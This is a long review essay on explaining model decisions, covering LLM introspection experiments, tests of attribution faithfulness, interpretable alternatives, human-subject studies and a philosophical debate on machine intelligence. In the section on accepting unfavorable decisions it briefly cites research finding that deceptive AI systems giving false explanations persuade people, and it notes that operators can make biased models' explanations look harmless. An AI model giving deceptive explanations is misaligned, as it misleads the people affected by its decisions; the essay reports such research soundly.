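For a self-explanation to report a cause, the model would need some access to its own processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the internal state it describes. That influence must be internal, so a model that infers its state from its own earlier text doesn't qualify. The model must also represent the state as its own. If a model outputs "love" because someone has stimulated its features for love, that alone doesn't mean it has recognized anything about itself.

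Lindsey tested this by adding known concepts to a model's internal activity. In one trial, Lindsey derived the concept by subtracting the model's activity on an ordinary prompt from its activity on a prompt in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting, before the injection could have affected any text for the model to read back. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the best of the models tested, detected and identified the injected concept about 20% of the time under the most favorable settings. Lindsey says that failures are the norm and that the experiments don't directly establish the fourth condition.

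Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to explaining an answer. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if the model had written it. The model's answers normally described the word as an accident, but they described it as intentional if Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activity. The model's account of its own output therefore depended on earlier internal states, as a faithful explanation would. The claim that the word was intentional was still false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

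Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show introspection in a strong sense. A model might notice something unusual without representing that someone has altered its internal activity. To separate the two, they added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the prompt's influence from an injection. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on Claude because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its internal activity.

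They also reexamined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers derive from the models' own activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did about as well or better, so a model could succeed at this task without access to its own internal activity. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports more favorable results. The researchers changed a model's internal states while keeping the visible text the same, found that its reports changed, and concluded that the model processes information about its own state before answering. Clues in the input can't explain that change, but the experiment tested states that researchers had deliberately disturbed, and a refused applicant wants to know about an ordinary decision.

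Results on more ordinary self-reports are mixed. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) argues that a model's description of its "creative" process isn't introspection. It accepts a minimal case of introspection, in which a model correctly inferred its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Lindsey's conditions would exclude that case if the model inferred the setting from its own text. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

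Plunkett and colleagues (2025), whose work Singh and colleagues summarize, provide the result most relevant to the loan applicant. They trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the features in a decision, and the models could then report those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have inferred them from common sense. But Plunkett and colleagues accept that the models may have been recalling stored facts about how they generally decide, without observing any particular decision. A lender's model with that ability could correctly report that missed payments count heavily, but fail to report that it had misread a date in this applicant's file and counted an on-time payment as missed.

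## Do the explanations describe the model correctly?

Developers can check a model's outputs against known results, but they have no record of the true reasons for an output. Expert opinion is a poor substitute. The model in Lipton's example treats asthma as lowering the risk of death from pneumonia, and a doctor would probably reject that explanation even though it describes the model correctly. Agreement between methods isn't good evidence either because, as Katakam (2026) points out in *AGOP-IxG*, it favors methods that resemble each other, whether or not they are right. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests.

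### Randomizing the model

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if someone erases that learning. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random values, one layer after another from the output backward, and recomputing the saliency maps each time. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to highlight regions of an image, passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomized.

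A second test used networks trained to memorize shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, so they hadn't learned what distinguishes one digit from another. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

Maps like these look convincing because they trace outlines. An edge detector, which uses neither the model nor its training data, produces similar pictures. With Integrated Gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomization, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions was soon unrelated to the original. The method multiplies by the pixel values, so the image shows up in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

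Passing the randomization test is weak evidence that a method is faithful, because a method that turned the weights into arbitrary numbers would also pass. Failing isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed.

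### Deleting features and retraining

A more direct test is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. But an image with parts deleted is unlike the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem with ROAR, a procedure that replaces the top-ranked features with uninformative values throughout the dataset, trains a new model from scratch and measures its accuracy. A ranking is better if accuracy falls faster as more features are removed. On image networks, many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

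After retraining, the test measures a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a lender's model uses income, and the files also contain a postcode group that exactly matches low income. If the developers delete income and retrain the model, it can use the postcode group instead without losing accuracy. Income would then appear unimportant, although the original model depended on it.

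Katakam used ROAR to compare five explanation methods on two real datasets, one about incomes and one about credit-card defaults. The methods were SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Katakam's own AGOP-IxG, which filters out gradient directions that look like noise. Katakam scored each method by the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The scores ranged from 0.3940 to 0.4005 on the income data and from 0.3743 to 0.3834 on the credit data. Integrated Gradients scored best on one dataset and LIME on the other, and Katakam concluded that "no single method dominates."

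The results may be close because all five methods are good or because the test can't detect the differences between them. They also come from rankings averaged over thousands of cases, so they are little help in judging whether any one applicant's explanation is right.

### Synthetic data with known answers

Researchers can get around the lack of known correct explanations by creating artificial data in which they decide which features matter. Katakam created three tasks, each with 5,000 cases and 20 features, and trained a network on each task. Only five or six of the features in each task affected the correct answer. The table gives the average correlation between each method's ranking of the features and the true ranking.

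| Task | AGOP-IxG | SHAP | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.707 | 0.642 | 0.696 | 0.559 |
| Nonlinear | 0.516 | 0.511 | 0.358 | 0.403 |
| With interactions | 0.534 | 0.466 | 0.230 | 0.432 |

LIME came close to the best result on the linear task and had the worst on the other two, as expected, because it fits a straight line. On the task with interactions, SHAP gave about half of its total attribution to features that had no effect on the correct answer.

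However, some of that attribution may have been faithful. The answer key describes how Katakam generated the data, but the network may have learned something else. On the two harder tasks, it fitted the training data perfectly, including labels that random noise had made wrong, so it may well have used irrelevant features to memorize those labels.

*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) used synthetic data with three informative features and seven redundant ones derived from them. When the redundant features contained little noise, a random forest relied on them more than on the original three. LIME's explanations then matched the model much better than they matched the answer key, so scoring LIME against the key would have understated how accurately it described the model.

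Another way to get correct explanations for comparison is to use a model whose workings are already visible. OpenXAI, a widely used benchmark, treats the coefficients of a logistic regression as the correct explanation. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) objects that these coefficients are the same for every case. By that standard, an applicant with a missed payment and one with a clean record should get identical explanations, and a method that ignores the individual case can score highly.

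Researchers can change a feature inside a language model and measure the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 internal features and compared the effects with the features' SHAP values. The SHAP values had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and no reliable relationship with its direction.

### Rankings that don't carry over

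A method that works well on one model may work badly on another. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight image models, using 1,000 images. One of their tests, the Pointing Game, checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a box drawn around the object. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three of the models and 0.55 on another, where it came last. The correlation between the methods' rankings on two models averaged 0.35, so a method's ranking first on one model is only a weak reason to expect it to rank first on another.

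The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because the boxes were so large that a random point would land inside 61% of the time. Only 51% to 60% of Grad-CAM's attribution on those three models fell within the object's exact outline. Any test of location also assumes that the model should use the object to make its decision. If a model recognized boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and fail the test.

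Nishankar and colleagues tested faithfulness with a standard measure called faithfulness correlation, which alters random groups of features and compares the change in output with the sum of those features' attributions. A perfect method would score 1. The methods' average scores were all between −0.072 and 0.085, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). The test used only 20 groups per image, so a test with more groups might distinguish the methods. A second faithfulness measure distinguished them somewhat better, but Grad-CAM's score on it was positive for one model and negative for another.

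### Correct answers to different questions

None of these tests is necessary for the loan model, because the table of eight scores contains the whole model. Yet the methods rank the refused applicant's problems differently.

| Question | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much would fixing only this problem raise her score? | income, 17 | debt, 15 | missed payment, 10 |
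| How much would this problem alone lower the reference applicant's score? | missed payment, 15 | income, 10 | debt, 8 |
| What is its share of the 40-point gap, averaged over every order? (Shapley value) | income, 14.3 | missed payment, 13.3 | debt, 12.3 |

A problem arises when a lender names two reasons without saying which question they answer. The reasons would be income and debt according to the first row, but income and the missed payment according to the other two.

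Tests of faithfulness can conflict in the same way. Two common ones apply to a short list of reasons. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the listed features are removed, and more is better. Sufficiency measures how much it changes when only the listed features are kept, and less is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. This happens with the refused applicant, whose score is 40:

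| Reasons listed | Score with both fixed | Change | Score with only these two | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| income, debt | 65 | 25 | 50 | 10 |
| income, missed payment | 72 | 32 | 55 | 15 |
| debt, missed payment | 70 | 30 | 57 | 17 |

Income and debt are the best pair by sufficiency but the worst by comprehensiveness. Checking whether the attributions add up to the right total is simpler, but it wouldn't resolve this conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods like SHAP pass that check automatically. An explanation that attributed all 40 points to debt would also pass.

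Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete without specifying what readers should take the explanation to mean. They apply this to a proposal by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that refusal letters list the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 evenly, giving each factor 2, so a letter with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

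Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone has the opposite weakness. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, and an applicant has both, fixing one changes nothing, so neither is counted as a cause. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which ranking lenders should use. A lender could avoid much of the confusion by telling applicants which question its reasons answer.

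In practice, people often choose between explanations informally. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) interviewed data scientists and compared six explanation methods on four datasets for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order and in which direction. Data scientists who were shown conflicting explanations tended to choose between them by rules of thumb, such as picking the one that better matched their intuition. This favors explanations that sound plausible, whether or not they describe the model correctly, which is the problem that faithfulness tests are supposed to solve.

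Even the way developers encode the data affects the explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that dividing numerical features into ranges changed both SHAP's and LIME's attributions. The usual measure of how well LIME's simple model fits stayed about the same, so it did not reveal the change.

### What an attribution can't reveal about nearby cases

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that an applicant who sees a negative SHAP or Integrated Gradients value beside "income" can't infer from it that earning more would raise her score.

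Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness means that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for the reference inputs. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get in a model that used only that feature. The theorem also assumes that features can take many values, that some reference inputs lie outside the neighborhood of the case, and that the model could be any of a rich family of functions. Functions made of a few straight pieces are enough, and ordinary neural networks can reproduce those.

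A single feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose a model uses only income, gives someone earning $30,000 a score of 40, and has an average score of 60. Completeness requires the attribution to be 40 − 60 = −20. The score could rise steadily between $25,000 and $35,000 in one such model and fall over that range in another, with different scores at other incomes to keep the average at 60. Income gets −20 in both models, so you can't tell from the attribution whether a raise would help. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

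Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a person who uses the attribution to decide whether the score is rising or falling. Let specificity be the chance of a correct answer that the person can count on for every rising model, and sensitivity the same for every falling model. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than that.

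This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such models. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

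The theorem does not apply in several cases. Attributions reveal the behavior of a linear model, and a gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. The most useful way around the theorem is to run the model again with different inputs. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too steeply, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For the loan model, one run is enough to learn that clearing the missed payment would bring the applicant to 50.

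The theorem shows only that people can go wrong when they read SHAP values as forecasts, not that SHAP miscalculates anything. But *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions to groups instead.

### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask whether an explanation tells its recipient anything about the model beyond the output itself. Suppose an applicant knows that a lender uses a decision tree but doesn't know which one. Her score rules out every tree that would have given her a different score. Call the remaining set F_predict. The explanation rules out the trees that would have produced a different explanation, which leaves a smaller set, F_explain. With S standing for a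 random sample of other cases, the explanation is informative if

Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

Here "on S" means all the patterns of outputs that models in the set can produce for the sample. An explanation is therefore informative if it has some chance of ruling out a pattern that was possible before.

For trees of unlimited depth, SHAP fails even this modest test. With continuous features, SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. People in a random sample practically never share an exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can isolate each of them in a tiny region of the input space and give them any score without changing the applicant's SHAP values. Explaining more cases doesn't help, because the same construction works for any finite number of them.

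If the applicant knows that the tree has a depth of at most K, it can have no more than 2^K leaves. Once the sample has more cases than that, some cases must share a leaf, and the SHAP values do rule out some patterns. This may not help much in practice. A tree with a depth of 6 has at most 64 leaves, but a model that adds up a hundred such trees is equivalent to a single tree with a depth of up to 600. The proof would then need a sample of around 2^600 cases.

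Likewise, gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because a function can bend sharply right next to the case. They are informative if there is a known limit on how fast the gradient changes. But some explanations are informative even for very complex models. A counterfactual is informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one, since every closer input must then have the original label, and an anchor is informative if it has no exceptions. Most programs in use search for a good counterfactual or anchor without guaranteeing these properties. Logic-based methods can guarantee them, but only with the long explanations and heavy computation described earlier.

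The definition is strict, counting an explanation as informative only if it rules out a pattern with certainty. Someone who thinks a lender's model is unlikely to treat similar applicants very differently could still reasonably learn from a SHAP explanation, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work. They also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest also telling recipients how complex or stable the model is. Their negative results hold even when the operator is honest, and a dishonest operator can also make a biased model's explanations look harmless.

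### Using an interpretable model instead

Rudin drew a more radical conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), arguing that institutions should make such decisions with models people can read. An institution could use a post-hoc explanation as its model if the two matched in every case. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some people, who have no way of knowing they are affected.

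The lender in the loan example could follow this advice by using a scorecard that starts at 82 points and subtracts 15 for low income, 13 for high debt and 14 for a missed payment. The scorecard would make the same decision as the original model for all eight kinds of applicant, and the refused applicant would still score 40. All three questions in the table above would have the same answers, 15, 13 and 14, because the problems would no longer interact. Other applicants' scores would change by up to 4 points, which would matter if the lender also used the scores to set interest rates.

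On real tabular data, an interpretable model can often replace a complex one without much loss of accuracy. Rudin's best-known example is a short list of rules based on age, sex and past offenses, which predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) predicted deaths from pneumonia with a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and, in their version, a few effects of pairs of features. It was at least as accurate as a random forest, and doctors could see the misleading effect of asthma directly in the model. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy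 and interpretability.

The evidence is weaker for images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with learned examples. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks it was based on. But an ordinary network still computes the similarities, so a person can follow only the last steps.

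For text, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) designed a language model that builds its predictions from a fixed set of meanings for each word. In *Backpack Language Models*, they report that it needed 170 million parameters to match a standard model with 124 million. It too is only partly readable because a standard network sets how much weight each meaning gets. Both models are tiny by 2026 standards. No model that a person can follow from input to output comes close to the leading language models.

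Defenders of post-hoc methods rely mainly on this gap. Khadka and colleagues argue that interpretable models handle complex relationships poorly in data with many features. If a hospital's only accurate model for reading scans is a deep network, patients could die if the hospital gave it up, and an imperfect explanation may still reveal that the network is responding to a label printed on the image. Lipton's point about size also applies, because no one could in practice read an additive model with thousands of curves.

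Another defense is that even an approximate explanation can expose an error that someone can then confirm, as LIME's did with the newsgroup classifier. Post-hoc methods are also available to people who can't choose the model, such as an auditor examining a lender's system from outside. These defenses don't help a lender choosing a new model for a few dozen columns of data. The lender can also train an interpretable model, measure how much accuracy it would lose, and keep the complex one only if the extra accuracy matters more than a reliable explanation.

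## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Finding out whether an explanation helps people requires experiments on people, because tests of faithfulness only compare the explanation with the model. Researchers look for four main effects. An explanation may help a loan officer understand the lender's model. It may lead the officer to rely on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong, and to make better decisions as a result. It may also make a refused applicant more willing to accept the outcome. Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the others.

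### Trusting a model without understanding it

A direct test of understanding is to ask people what the model will do in a new case, but many studies use questionnaires instead. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) had 213 people rate a system that searches for good settings for a process. They trusted the system more when it gave an explanation, whether as a picture, a set of rules or ordinary text. But two of the six rating scales showed no consistent gain, including the one for how understandable and predictable the system seemed.

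Whether an explanation helps also depends on how well the recipient knows the field. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier research in which no type of explanation did much to improve the performance of people with limited knowledge of the field. Most loan applicants have similarly limited knowledge of lending.

### Knowing when to rely on the model

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition on which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. To measure this, an experimenter can ask for a first judgment, show the model's advice and then ask for a final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes:

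| First judgment | Model's advice | Person keeps the first judgment | Person switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | wrong | correct self-reliance | over-reliance |
| wrong | right | under-reliance | correct reliance on the model |

If the first judgment and the advice agree, the final decision reveals nothing about reliance.

A single overall figure for appropriate reliance can be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser was right in 75% of trials. Participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of trials when they saw only the advice, 63.9% when they also saw an explanation in ordinary language, and 66.9% when the adviser gave explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The figure rose because participants followed the adviser more often, and it was usually right, not because they became better at telling good advice from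 bad. Someone who followed it every time would have scored 75%, so an explanation that persuaded people to accept all the advice without judging it would have produced a higher figure than any of these.

The best-known medical trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. It recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half also saw heatmaps of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. The table gives the change in accuracy from the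 73.0% baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, but this gain was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

More faithful explanations might not have helped. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heatmap highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well away from the lungs. The heatmap showed evidence of the bias, but a clinician still had to realize that the highlighted bones meant the model was responding to age, and then distrust the prediction.

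### Deciding better

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference.

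It did matter whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI again 73%, and the two together 69%. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, a loan officer who predicts defaults less well than the model may have trouble using its explanations to catch its mistakes.

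In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful reading of the same experiments. Most participants never found out whether their decisions were correct, so they couldn't learn when the AI was reliable. When people got explanations without this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), though that estimate is based on 24 results and its credible interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback on purpose, so other differences between them may explain the result. Feedback is also hard to provide in lending, because a loan may take years to go bad and the lender rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

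Some apparent benefits of explanations come from the AI's advice itself. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants detected about 10% of infections with a standard clinical rule and 60% to 62% with the AI. But those who saw figures on the AI's performance did about as well as those who saw feature contributions or example cases. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions. Adding a saliency map raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that could easily be due to chance.

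The strongest recent result in favor of explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and had them all diagnose the same 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw a different form of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis.

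Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists notice the model's errors. Their own figures support this only in comparison with the list:

| What the radiologists saw | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The first group's advantage seems to have come mostly from accepting correct diagnoses, and they accepted these even when the reasoning contained errors.

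GPT-4 was also right in 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, so the groups weren't getting equally good advice. The results still favored the reasoning after a statistical adjustment for this difference. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect, although they note that this excludes cases where the AI's help made the most difference. The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

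### Accepting an unfavorable decision

People affected by a decision usually can't choose whether to follow the model, so researchers often measure their trust and their intention to object. In a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read a process explanation of how the AI worked, another read an outcome explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, explanations raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. On average, participants who read an explanation still leaned toward appealing, but less strongly, with scores of 4.46 for the process explanation and 4.33 for the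 outcome explanation, compared with 5.26 for no explanation.

The researchers attribute the effect to a sense of fair treatment. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background*, a survey of real defendants in Dutch criminal cases without AI, is consistent with this. Defendants who felt fairly treated trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest the outcome.

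A drop in appeals can be good or bad, depending on which appeals are dropped. An explanation that persuades someone to accept a decision can save them money and months of worry if the decision is correct, but it does harm if the decision is wrong. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and half of each group would normally appeal. An explanation that lowers this to 40% in both groups prevents 90 hopeless appeals but leaves 10 more mistakes uncorrected. An explanation that helped people judge their own cases would reduce hopeless appeals and increase appeals against mistakes.

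The court study can't show which kind of explanation its participants received, because they reacted to an imaginary ruling and had no real case to check. But the process explanation achieved most of the reduction, 0.80 points compared with 0.93, and a court could give everyone the same account of how its AI works. A lender could likewise tell the refused applicant that its model considers income, debt and payment history. That might reassure her, but it wouldn't point her to a mistake on her file.

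Explanations with no content can have a similar effect. Psychologists call them placebic, after a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz in which someone would ask to use a photocopier ahead of others "because I have to make copies". For small requests, this worked about as well as a real reason. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019) tested a small sample of 30 users of a program that recommended meals, and found that empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that false explanations can be persuasive too.

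Perceived fairness may also have little to do with understanding. In the pilot for *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), how fair people found a decision procedure correlated at 0.78 with their trust in the decision maker, but only at 0.23 with how understandable they found the explanation. Those who provide an explanation can also have different interests from those who receive it. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) notes that a medical app's explanations are meant to get users to follow its advice on where to seek care, while users want to know what is causing their symptoms.

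However, misleading explanations don't always win people's trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested three classifiers: one nearly always right, one right about three-quarters of the time and one nearly always wrong. Explanations didn't raise reported trust in any of them, and unfaithful explanations lowered trust in the middle one. Participants labeled the same items themselves, so they could see how often the classifier was wrong. Someone who receives a single court ruling or loan refusal can't see that.

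### Explanations that people can check

One reply to these results is that researchers have tested the wrong explanations. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people ignore an explanation when checking it takes as much effort as doing the task. Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Over-reliance fell when the task was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. People can see at once whether a highlighted path through a maze hits a wall. A heatmap on an X-ray doesn't make a diagnosis that easy to check, which may be why it did so little for Jabbour's clinicians. By this standard, the best explanation for the refused applicant would name the missed payment and its date, since she can check those against her bank statements.

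A contrastive explanation gives the reason a model produced one output and not another, and counterfactuals are a common form. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or another attribution method. Counterfactuals scored significantly higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants weren't medical experts, and a gain in understanding doesn't show that doctors would diagnose better.

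*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. Among 199 participants, these designs significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a hospital or bank that chose its software by user satisfaction would probably reject them. Delaying the advice may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnosis in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards.

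## Are such models intelligent or fixed procedures, and does it matter for explanation?

A radiologist who reads a model's step-by-step reasoning may take it as the reasons behind the model's judgment, as they would a colleague's. Some philosophers think this is a mistake, because a trained model is a fixed procedure and procedures don't have reasons. On their view, an explanation can only trace what caused an output. Others hold that the best models are intelligent by the standards people apply to each other. If so, asking a model for its reasons may be as sensible as asking a doctor for theirs.

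### The case for a fixed procedure

After training, a model's parameters stay the same until somebody trains it again. The lender's model returns 40 for an applicant with all three problems every time it runs, and refusing her does not change its parameters. Anyone can trace the 40 through the arithmetic. But the model contains no judgment about whether a missed payment is a good reason to refuse a loan. If anyone made that judgment, it was the staff who chose the features, the past cases and the cutoff.

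This is hard to dispute for a table with eight rows. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle tried to show that it is equally true of a program that converses fluently. Stanford Law School's *Can Machines Think?* retells his argument, which imagines an English speaker who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with detailed rulebooks in English. People outside slip questions in Chinese under the door. The person inside matches the symbols against the rules and passes back coherent answers without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so following rules for symbols (syntax) isn't enough to grasp what they mean (semantics).

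The best-known reply is that the person is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the person memorized the rulebooks and left the room, they would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics think this begs the question, since the process in the person's head might understand Chinese even if the person doesn't.

Searle still has defenders. Przegalińska, in *AI is a marketing trick*, calls today's language models "sophisticated Chinese Rooms" and argues that a system that understood medical diagnosis should work reliably for all kinds of patients, whereas a pattern-matcher trained mostly on one group will fail on others. Such failures do occur, but doctors who trained mostly on one group of patients can make similar mistakes, so these failures don't cleanly distinguish pattern-matching from understanding.

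In a discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin makes a related argument that doesn't depend on intuitions about the room. A large enough look-up table could answer any typed question, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin concludes only that good answers don't prove intelligence, so it doesn't matter that the table would be larger than the visible universe. When we credit other people with intelligence, we rely partly on knowing that they are people, who probably produce their answers much as we do. Maudlin compares this to recognizing fruit at a glance, which works in a grocery store but not once you know that somebody has been making convincing fakes.

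### The case for intelligence

Maudlin was answering a February 2026 article in *Nature*, in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that language models already have general intelligence. They point out that we infer other people's understanding from what those people say and which problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. They see no good reason to demand more of a machine.

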